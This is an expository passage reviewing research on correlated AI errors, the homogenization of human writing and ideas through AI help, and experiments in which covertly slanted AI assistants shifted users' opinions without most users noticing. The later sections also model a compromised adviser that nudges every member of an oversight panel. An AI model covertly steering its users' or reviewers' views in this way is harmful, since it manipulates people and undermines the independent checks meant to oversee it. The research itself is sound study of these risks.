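Different AI models seem to make similar mistakes in forecasting. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlations between pairs of models range from 0.74 to 0.82, and the average rises slightly, to 0.78, without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. An average of three forecasts with errors this closely correlated is about as good as an average of 1.2 independent ones.

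But forecasters' errors can be correlated just because they are predicting the same outcomes, as with the two who answered 50% to everything. The strength of this effect depends on the size of two gaps. The first is between a forecast and the probability that the available evidence supports, and the second is between that probability and what happened. Forecasters who have the same evidence share the second gap.

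Let q be the chance that the evidence supports, and suppose that each forecaster misses it by a personal error unrelated to anyone else's. Let s² be the average square of these personal errors, and U the average of q(1 − q), which measures how far outcomes scatter around their chances. The correlation between two forecasters' total errors is then

U / (U + s²)

Suppose q is 30% on half the questions and 70% on the others, and each forecaster is at random 25 points too high or too low. Then U is 0.21, s² is 0.0625, and the correlation is 0.77. Forecasters who are always 25 points off and share no bias can therefore reproduce Spiro's figure.

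Spiro's other results allow a rough estimate of how much the outcomes contributed to the 0.77 correlation. The Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, while the models' errors were between 0.16 and 0.18. If the community's forecasts already reflected all the relevant information in the models' forecasts, the outcomes that surprised even the community would give the models an error correlation of about 0.5. The rest must come from the models departing from the community's forecasts in the same direction. Some of this shared departure is due to missing information rather than bias, because the models were given only a question's title and background, whereas Metaculus users could follow the news.

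The models' average errors give clearer evidence of a common mistake. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. A constant bias like this doesn't affect the correlation, because the calculation first subtracts each forecaster's average error. Nine checkers who followed three such models would all tend to overestimate the chance of the event.

Kim and colleagues' third data set has the same weakness as the forecasts. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then correlated the gaps between the models' ratings and a human's across models. Any quirk in the human rating affects every model's gap, which raises the correlation whether or not the models share a fault.

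A fair comparison with people would need individual human forecasters and models to answer the same questions on the same date with the same information. Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, which predates Metaculus, so its forecasters answered different questions. Comparing people and models of similar accuracy would also help, because a careless forecaster's large individual errors lower her correlation with everyone else.

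*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 73 scholars and 25 AI models predicted which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality. Predictions were scored from −1 to 1 against a statistical analysis of the papers. On single features linked to racial inequality, the average scholar scored 0.41 and the average model 0.42. Pooling the predictions within each group raised the scholars' score to 0.58 but the models' only to 0.48. The scholars' pooled score was still higher when the two groups were the same size. Averaged over the four prediction tasks, the scholars' predictions were 86% more diverse than the models'.

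Greater diversity did not always make the human crowd better. In naming pairs of features that jointly predict discussion of racial inequality, the average model scored 0.40 and the average person 0.13. Pooling narrowed the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. People and models also missed some of the same patterns. Papers with more female authors were among those most clearly linked to discussions of race, but only 18 of the 98 human and AI contributors predicted this correctly. The human crowd was therefore more diverse than the AI crowd but not independent. The study also tested only predictions about patterns in one academic literature.

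### Open-ended answers

Checkers also ask questions that have no answer key, such as what could go wrong with a plan. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared different models' answers to open requests. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they plotted the answers by similarity of meaning, two groups stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Across 100 open requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

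Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with the original data. They had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many different comparisons, each of them rare. So the two-group description was wrong, but the answers were still concentrated on one comparison.

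Their other objection is to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests. Those answers share no topic or format, so any two sensible answers to one request will look similar beside them. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the low score for unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, the level that had counted as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

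Neither team had human answers to compare with. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and people might well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks in 2025 and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap in the theories that models and people wrote to explain their predictions. In every comparison, at least 92% of the models' theories fell into one dense cluster of meaning, against at most 32% of the people's. The models' theories were also two to three times as long, which may account for part of the difference.

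A metaphor can't be wrong, so this evidence doesn't show how often models make the same mistake. If the similarity extended to lists of objections, a whole panel of checkers would hear the same few common objections and miss the same rare ones. A checker can reduce the similarity by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to deliberately depart from what most models would say, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. They did not establish whether the answers were as good.

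### Why the models resemble one another

Researchers have suggested several causes, but the evidence for most of them is thin. Companies train their models on much the same public text, then refine them in similar ways using people's ratings of the answers. Some may also train on text written by another company's model, which would pass on that model's errors. Spiro suggests that overlapping data, similar refinement and the models' common transformer design explain his result, but he did not test these explanations. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and AI-written training text as possible causes, but also leave the question open.

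Goel and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to separate the causes. They found a stronger link between accuracy and shared mistakes among models that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. This fits the idea that refinement makes models alike. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues that also fits this idea. In it, training on human preferences made a model's answers less varied than training on examples did. But a model's answers can become less varied without becoming more like those of another company's model. Goel and colleagues also looked at Mamba models, which have a different internal design, and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make mistakes differ.

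They found little sign that hard questions explain the trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. They also compared each model only with other developers' models, so the trend could not come from a company training a new model on its older one's output. Companies training on each other's output could still have contributed. Wrong answer keys are another possible cause. When a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a growing share of the errors as models improve.

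To find out why models make similar mistakes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as their data. Kim's and Goel's teams compared finished models, which differ in many respects. If shared data is the main cause, checkers gain little by switching between companies. Developers could more easily reduce similarities that come from how they refine their models.

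### What mixed groups of models gain

Even closely correlated models can correct some of one another's errors. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this with three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-nano from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google. In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from each of 14 photographs. They then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, trying to agree on a number.

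The average squared error of a single model's estimate, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.230. Averaging one estimate from each of the three models reduced it by 15%, to 0.195. If the models had been equally accurate, with unbiased and unrelated errors, averaging would have removed two thirds of the error. The number of disks is fixed, so the shared error can't be due to a chance outcome, and the models' estimates must have missed in similar directions. Discussion reduced the error further, to 0.164.

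Groups of three copies of one model did no better by discussing a question than by pooling their separate answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found the same when models rated papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and the ratings were compared with the human reviewers' decisions. Mixed groups, however, improved slightly through discussion. This matters for a checker who asks one model the same question three times and takes the agreement as confirmation.

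Google's model alone, however, beat the mixed groups at counting disks and at forecasting matches in the 2026 football World Cup, and Anthropic's beat them at rating papers. The case for mixing is that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best at which task. Google's model was the best at counting and forecasting but less accurate than the mixed groups at rating papers.

### Newer models

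Most of these measurements come from models of 2024 and 2025. Kim's and Goel's teams compared stronger models with weaker ones rather than following models over time, so their results predict, but don't demonstrate, that newer models will share more mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models on text, using fifteen that ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found in older models, so the newer models' answers were no more varied. But this figure concerns metaphors and repeated answers from one model, not errors shared by different companies' models.

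Higher accuracy reduces the errors that a panel of models shares, while closer correlation increases them. Suppose three models are each right 85% of the time and the correlation between their being right is 0.5. By the same calculation as for the three groups of reviewers, all three are wrong together on 7.7% of cases. If accuracy rises to 95% and the correlation to 0.8, the share falls to 4.0%. But when one model errs, the chance that a second company's model gets the answer right also falls, from 42% to 19%.

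## Experiments on writing and ideas

Similar answers from different companies' models make people's work more alike only if people adopt the models' suggestions. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether people do this, mostly with writing and brainstorming tasks. Most of the experiments randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task, and compare the results across people. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the model. In many of the experiments, raters who do not know which participants had AI help also judge the quality of each text.

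### How similarity is measured

Researchers usually compare texts with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They treat each list as an arrow and calculate how closely two arrows, A and B, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers in A and B, and ‖A‖ is the length of arrow A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

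Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about safety and one for how much it is about cost. Three reviewers write objections to a plan, and the embeddings of their objections are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The first two have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The third reviewer, who wrote only about safety, has a similarity of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The average over the three pairs is 0.79. If she takes advice and rewrites her objection as (4, 3), the average rises to 0.97.

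Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a plain meaning. The scores also depend on the embedding model. With one model used in these experiments, different people's answers to one task average about 0.35, while another model scores quite different story plots above 0.8, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

### Stories and essays

In the best-known experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. Another could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers could not change the prompt or paste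 the ideas into their stories. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did so.

A separate group of 600 people rated six stories each before learning which writers had used AI. Access to one AI idea raised the average novelty rating by 5.4%, and access to five raised it by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it was, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Before the task, each writer had taken a common test of creativity, which involved listing ten words as unlike one another as possible. Among writers who scored low, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%. This brought their stories level with those of the highest scorers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

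The stories also became more alike, though not by much. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores in the unaided group, though the percentages are sometimes quoted as increases in similarity itself. The AI-assisted stories were also about four points closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, which suggests writers used those ideas as a starting point.

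Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the range of stories shrinks. Similarly, a shared adviser can make each member of a panel more accurate but the panel as a whole less accurate. But stories have no true value to compare them against, so the experiment can't show whether the collection as a whole got worse.

Argumentative essays are closer to what checkers write. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers through the freelance site Upwork. In each session, a writer wrote three essays of about 300 words on different topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback. Writers could press a key to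 see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and the models supplied about a third of the text. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to its key points, about seven on average, and measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic. The overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT score differed significantly from the score for essays written alone. They then grouped key points that were nearly the same and counted the distinct ones. At one similarity threshold, 94% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 88% in those written with InstructGPT. Each set of a hundred essays contained nearly 700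 points, so the number of distinct points fell from about 645 to about 600. InstructGPT lowered the share of distinct points by three to six percentage points at all four thresholds.

The loss of diversity came from InstructGPT's text. The points that writers contributed themselves were no more alike when they used InstructGPT than when they used GPT-3. But InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11. The two models supplied about the same amount of text, so the most likely cause is InstructGPT's extra training on human feedback. GPT-3 may have had a small effect too, since its figures fall between those for InstructGPT and those for unaided writing on nearly every measure, and a sample of a hundred essays could easily be too small to detect a difference of that size.

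AI help didn't make the lists of key points longer, even though the model had contributed about 40% of the points in a typical essay. The model's points seem to have replaced points the writers would have made themselves. However, GPT-3.5, which produced the lists, might make them a similar length whatever it reads.

AI suggestions can also move one group's writing towards another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics tied to their own cultures, such as a favourite food or festival. Some had an autocomplete tool that ran on ChatGPT's technology. They found that the tool saved the Americans more effort than it saved the Indians, and that it led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. It changed what participants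 wrote as well as how they wrote it. An institution that picks panel members from different backgrounds, hoping they will notice different things, could lose some of that benefit if the members use AI suggestions.

### Brainstorming

The effect can be much larger when the task is to come up with ideas. In 2024, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published experiments in which each participant submitted one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household object, with help from ChatGPT, a web search or neither. Raters found the ChatGPT ideas 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*.

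Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed these experiments in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), looking at the whole pool of ideas. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, the ChatGPT groups' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. In the ChatGPT group, 94% of the ideas had overlapping concepts, and nine people working separately called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea in the unaided group was unique.

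Only one experiment showed no clear drop in the variety of ideas. Its researchers suggest in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* that the task may have been too narrow for ideas to vary much in any group. The convergence was partly due to users, many of whom typed similar prompts. Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5. Axios (2025) reported in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's.

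Barrett Anderson, Jash Hemant Shah and Max Kreminski found a similar pattern in a 2024 experiment on tools that help people think of ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, individual ChatGPT users produced more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike because the model gave them similar suggestions.

How people use the model also seems to matter. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Chen and Chan of people writing advertisements. By Wan and Kalman's account, the similarity between different people's advertisements rose by 60% when AI wrote the drafts, and by 32% when people wrote the drafts and AI reviewed them.

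### What the pooled experiments show

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI, and saw no sign that it came from journals preferring to publish positive results. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the pooled effect at 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted text would be closer to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unaided text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

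The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they could answer almost anything, such as when listing creative uses for a paperclip (both examples are from Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences among the other kinds of task, which were open-ended lists, writing and visual art. They suggest that people who need a specific solution rely more on the model's predictable suggestions. If the effect is largest for tasks with a definite goal but many possible answers, such as looking for flaws in a proposal, this finding can be reconciled with the experiment in which ChatGPT made no clear difference.

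Most other meta-analyses measure creative performance rather than similarity. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 44 studies and found that people working with AI did significantly better on creative tasks than people working alone. Biskjaer and de Rooij, in *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, compared AI models' ideas with people's in 17 studies and found a small advantage for the models that was not statistically significant. Neither result contradicts the finding on similarity, because each person's idea can get better while the ideas as a group become more alike. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants and examined both how creative the models are and whether people who use them produce ideas that are creative and diverse.

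The experiments described so far used models that are now several generations old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that each such study covers only particular models at one time, and that the sameness could fade as the technology matures or persist. More capable models might tailor their answers better to each user's situation, which would make different users' answers less alike.

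### Whether different prompts restore variety

Wan and Kalman argue that AI help needn't make people's work converge, and that it does so because of how researchers and companies set up the tools. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every writer with the same topic received ideas that GPT-4 had produced from the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran the prompt for the story set on another planet 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100.

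They then had another OpenAI model, o1-preview, invent ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots in the character of each persona. The average similarity was 87.4 between plots from the same persona and 82.9 between plots from different personas. Comparing these scores with the original prompt's is imperfect because that prompt went to GPT-4, an older model, but the two scores can be compared with each other because GPT-4o wrote all 300 plots.

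In the second part of the study, people wrote stories with or without access to the personas' plots. Stories written with access were as varied as those written without it, and there was some evidence that access to a single plot made stories more varied. So people can use AI ideas without their stories becoming more alike, at least in short fiction, if different people receive different ideas.

To use this remedy, an institution would have to give each checker a different persona. Checkers who open the same chatbot and type much the same question would be in the same position as Doshi and Hauser's writers. Prompts may also add only limited variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models from several companies to be more creative. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas still had much in common and leaned strongly towards digital and technological solutions.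 A persona also gives the model no new information, so a model that has misread a file will probably repeat the mistake under every persona.

Inoshita and colleagues found that the effect of prompts depends on which feature of the writing one measures. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College in three ways. One prompt simply asked it to improve the essay. Another asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs better. The third asked it to rewrite the essay in its own way. With the original essays and 1,375 that the model wrote from scratch, this made 6,875 texts. GPT-5 scored each text on six structural features, and the researchers compared how widely the scores varied.

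The variance of scores for cohesion, which is how well the parts of an essay fit together, fell by 70% to 78%, so an essay's typical distance from the average roughly halved. This may not be a bad thing, since many of the students' essays could have been more cohesive. But scores for the range of perspectives in an essay became more varied. Scores for depth of argument became less varied with one prompt and more varied with a more specific one. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization comes from how people use AI rather than from AI itself.

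This study is hard to apply to people who take advice, for two reasons. The model rewrote the essays without the students, so the study doesn't show what writers do with a model's suggestions. And a wide spread of scores doesn't mean the essays contain different ideas. If the model added the same counterargument to half the essays, scores for range of perspectives might well become more varied, but a reader of all the essays would learn only one new argument.

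### After people stop using the tool

Few experiments have followed people after they stopped using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, studied 61 university students for a week and tested them again a month later. Each day, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and then proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the other 30 did not.

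The students with ChatGPT produced more novel and useful ideas while they had it, but this advantage disappeared on the seventh day. Their answers also became more alike, and this effect lasted longer. On the first day, average similarity was about the same in the two groups, 0.35 for those who would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 for the others. A month after the experiment, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without help, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the rest.

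This difference was statistically significant, but it comes from a single task with about thirty people in each group. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that tested for one, though they call this evidence preliminary. Padmakumar and He found that the text people wrote themselves was no different when a model was helping them. These results are compatible, because Padmakumar and He studied single writing sessions, while Liu and colleagues studied five days of use. Padmakumar and He also warned that repeated use might have a different effect.

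### From fewer ideas to fewer objections

None of these experiments asked people to check a proposal or reach a verdict, and checkers who write alike may still disagree. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Writing tools make language more similar* (2026), an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that AI had made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. Embedding scores are also a poor guide to verdicts. Memos for and against destroying the last samples of a virus would share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model would probably score them as similar.

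It is more plausible that people who produce fewer distinct ideas will also raise fewer distinct objections. This matters because a panel that discusses a proposal needs only one member to notice a flaw, whereas a panel that votes needs a majority to be right. Suppose each of nine reviewers has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in a plan. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Now suppose each reviewer relies half the time on an adviser's list of objections instead of searching. If the flaw isn't on the list, each reviewer's chance of finding it falls to 10%, and the panel's to 61%. If the flaw is on the list, the panel is almost certain to raise it. The adviser helps on average if its list includes the flaw in more than about 65% of cases.

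This loss occurs only if the adviser's list replaces the reviewers' own search. Padmakumar and He's experiment is the best evidence that it might, because their participants were making arguments and the model's points seem to have displaced some of their own. The brainstorming studies by Meincke's and Anderson's teams are also relevant to objections, since they compared people's ideas and not just their style. Doshi and Hauser's results are less relevant because they concern plots rather than arguments, and those of Agarwal and colleagues mainly concern style. The variation in perspectives in Inoshita and colleagues' study does not show that AI would broaden a panel's objections, because they did not count how many different perspectives appeared across all the essays.

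None of these researchers tested whether the lost ideas were good ones. The roughly 45 points missing from the InstructGPT essays may have been weak arguments. A panel that raises fewer objections could even do better if the adviser's list contains the most important ones.

Meincke suggests that teams come up with their own ideas before using AI. In the example of the nine reviewers, if each searched for flaws before reading the adviser's list, the panel would still find an unlisted flaw 87% of the time, and it would also raise every flaw on the list. But if Liu and colleagues are right that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, reviewers who consult an adviser every day may think of a narrower range of objections even when they search alone.

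## Experiments on opinions

A panel with fewer distinct ideas might raise fewer objections, but its decisions depend on what its members believe. Several teams have tested whether AI help changes people's beliefs by giving them models with a known bias and checking whether their opinions moved towards it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good, and for the other half that it is bad. Writers with either version were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that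 version's side.

The assistants also changed participants' opinions. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the unaided group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the slant was stronger in posts that people wrote quickly. But it was still clear in five-sentence posts that took people four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model. The slant also appeared from the first sentence, whereas gradual persuasion would have had a growing effect. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

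Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the team found a similar effect when it repeated the experiment on another topic.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's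 side than the unaided group. The list had a weaker effect, which supports the idea that the act of writing matters. About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions also shifted.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Those who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that this happened to participants of all political leanings. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters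 of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Both teams gave their assistants a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, so the results don't show how far an ordinary chatbot moves its users. They also measured only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session, and Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shifts in the later study would last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

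### Biases that people learn

A checker may also learn an adviser's bias and apply it to cases where she gets no advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In one task, people glimpsed twelve faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first fifty participants called 53% of them sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, so favouring the more common answer helped it predict them.

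Fifty new participants then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% for a separate group who saw other people's answers. More importantly, the first group's initial answers drifted, though they gave these before seeing the classifier's answer to that set. They called 49.9% of sets sad before they worked with the classifier and 61% by the last of six rounds. The answers of the group that saw other people's answers did not drift in this way. The drift was smaller when Glickman and Sharot told people that the classifier's answers came from a person, so the AI label was part of the cause.

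Having checkers record a private judgment before they see the AI's advice is a weaker safeguard after many cases with the same adviser, because their private judgments may already reflect its bias.

In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was heading right. One algorithm always gave the true share. Another overestimated it by about 25 percentage points on average, and a third made random errors in both directions. The errors of the last two were the same size on average, but only the algorithm that overestimated made people's own estimates more biased, raising them from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. In a follow-up where people used only that algorithm, the bias reached about 5 points. An institution that compared the two faulty algorithms by the average size of their errors would have rated them equal, although only one gave all its users the same mistake.

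The accurate algorithm reduced the typical error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People who work with a good adviser can therefore become better checkers, even when they judge alone. Participants thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the effects were the same size.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for portraits of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%, but did not rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

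Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the adviser. Participants decided whether simulated tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether they had more dark or light cells. Some participants saw a label on each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35% of the samples of this type, compared with 6% in the unaided group. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without labels. Those who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of this type, compared with 5% in the other group. They also leaned towards the AI's mistaken answer on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled.

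In another experiment, practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. One group misclassified 7% of the samples while working alone and 37% when they then worked with the AI. A group that began with the AI misclassified 37% of the samples with it and 33% when they then worked alone. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

At these error rates, a majority of nine people drawn at random from the unaided group in the 199-person experiment would misclassify fewer than one in 10,000 of the samples that the AI gets wrong. The majority would misclassify about one in six if the nine were using the AI, and about one in 80 if they had used it earlier. However, the participants in all these experiments were students or online recruits, and the unaided phase was part of the same task as the aided one. Experienced checkers might resist the bias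 better or unlearn it sooner.

### Whether warnings help

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

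Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success with the tissue samples. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes and picked up less of its bias than people who learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning that AI can make errors also reduced the bias. But people who had the AI and a warning still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

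One likely reason for the difference is that a warned participant could look at the tissue sample again and see which cells were more numerous. An opinion on the death penalty can't be checked this way, and people who think they reasoned for themselves may see nothing to correct. If so, warnings should help most when checkers can examine the evidence directly and least when the question depends on values or on how to weigh arguments.

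### A small push on every member of a panel

These experiments are most relevant to the case of a compromised adviser. Their assistants pushed people in a direction that someone else had chosen, and few writers noticed. In Vicente and Matute's study, the AI labelled most samples correctly but was wrong every time on one type.

Small shifts in the opinions of a panel's members can have a large effect on its decision if they all go the same way, because they don't cancel out when the votes are counted. Suppose each of nine reviewers is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. If they vote independently, the panel approves it half the time. Then suppose they all use an assistant that shifts their opinions toward approval by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the shift that Jakesch and colleagues measured. If opinions follow a bell curve, each reviewer's chance of voting for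 the proposal rises from 50% to 58%. This changes about one vote in thirteen, so it would be hard to notice in any one reviewer. Yet the panel's chance of approving the proposal rises to 69%, and in a body of 101 members it would rise to about 95%.

If each reviewer instead had a different assistant, equally likely to lean either way, the panel would still approve the proposal half the time. The harm comes from a shared assistant pushing all the reviewers in the same direction.

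A push has the most effect when reviewers are evenly split. If the proposal is bad and each reviewer has a 70% chance of rejecting it, the same push raises the chance that a majority wrongly approves it from 10% to 21%. The effect is about the same as if reviewers followed a wrong adviser in one case out of ten. That rate is well below the point at which a large panel stops outvoting the adviser.

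In these calculations, a checker's verdict is assumed to shift as much as opinions about social media did after about six minutes' work. A trained reviewer who has a file to read may shift less. But she may also use the adviser every day, and the bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments grew as people kept working with the AI.

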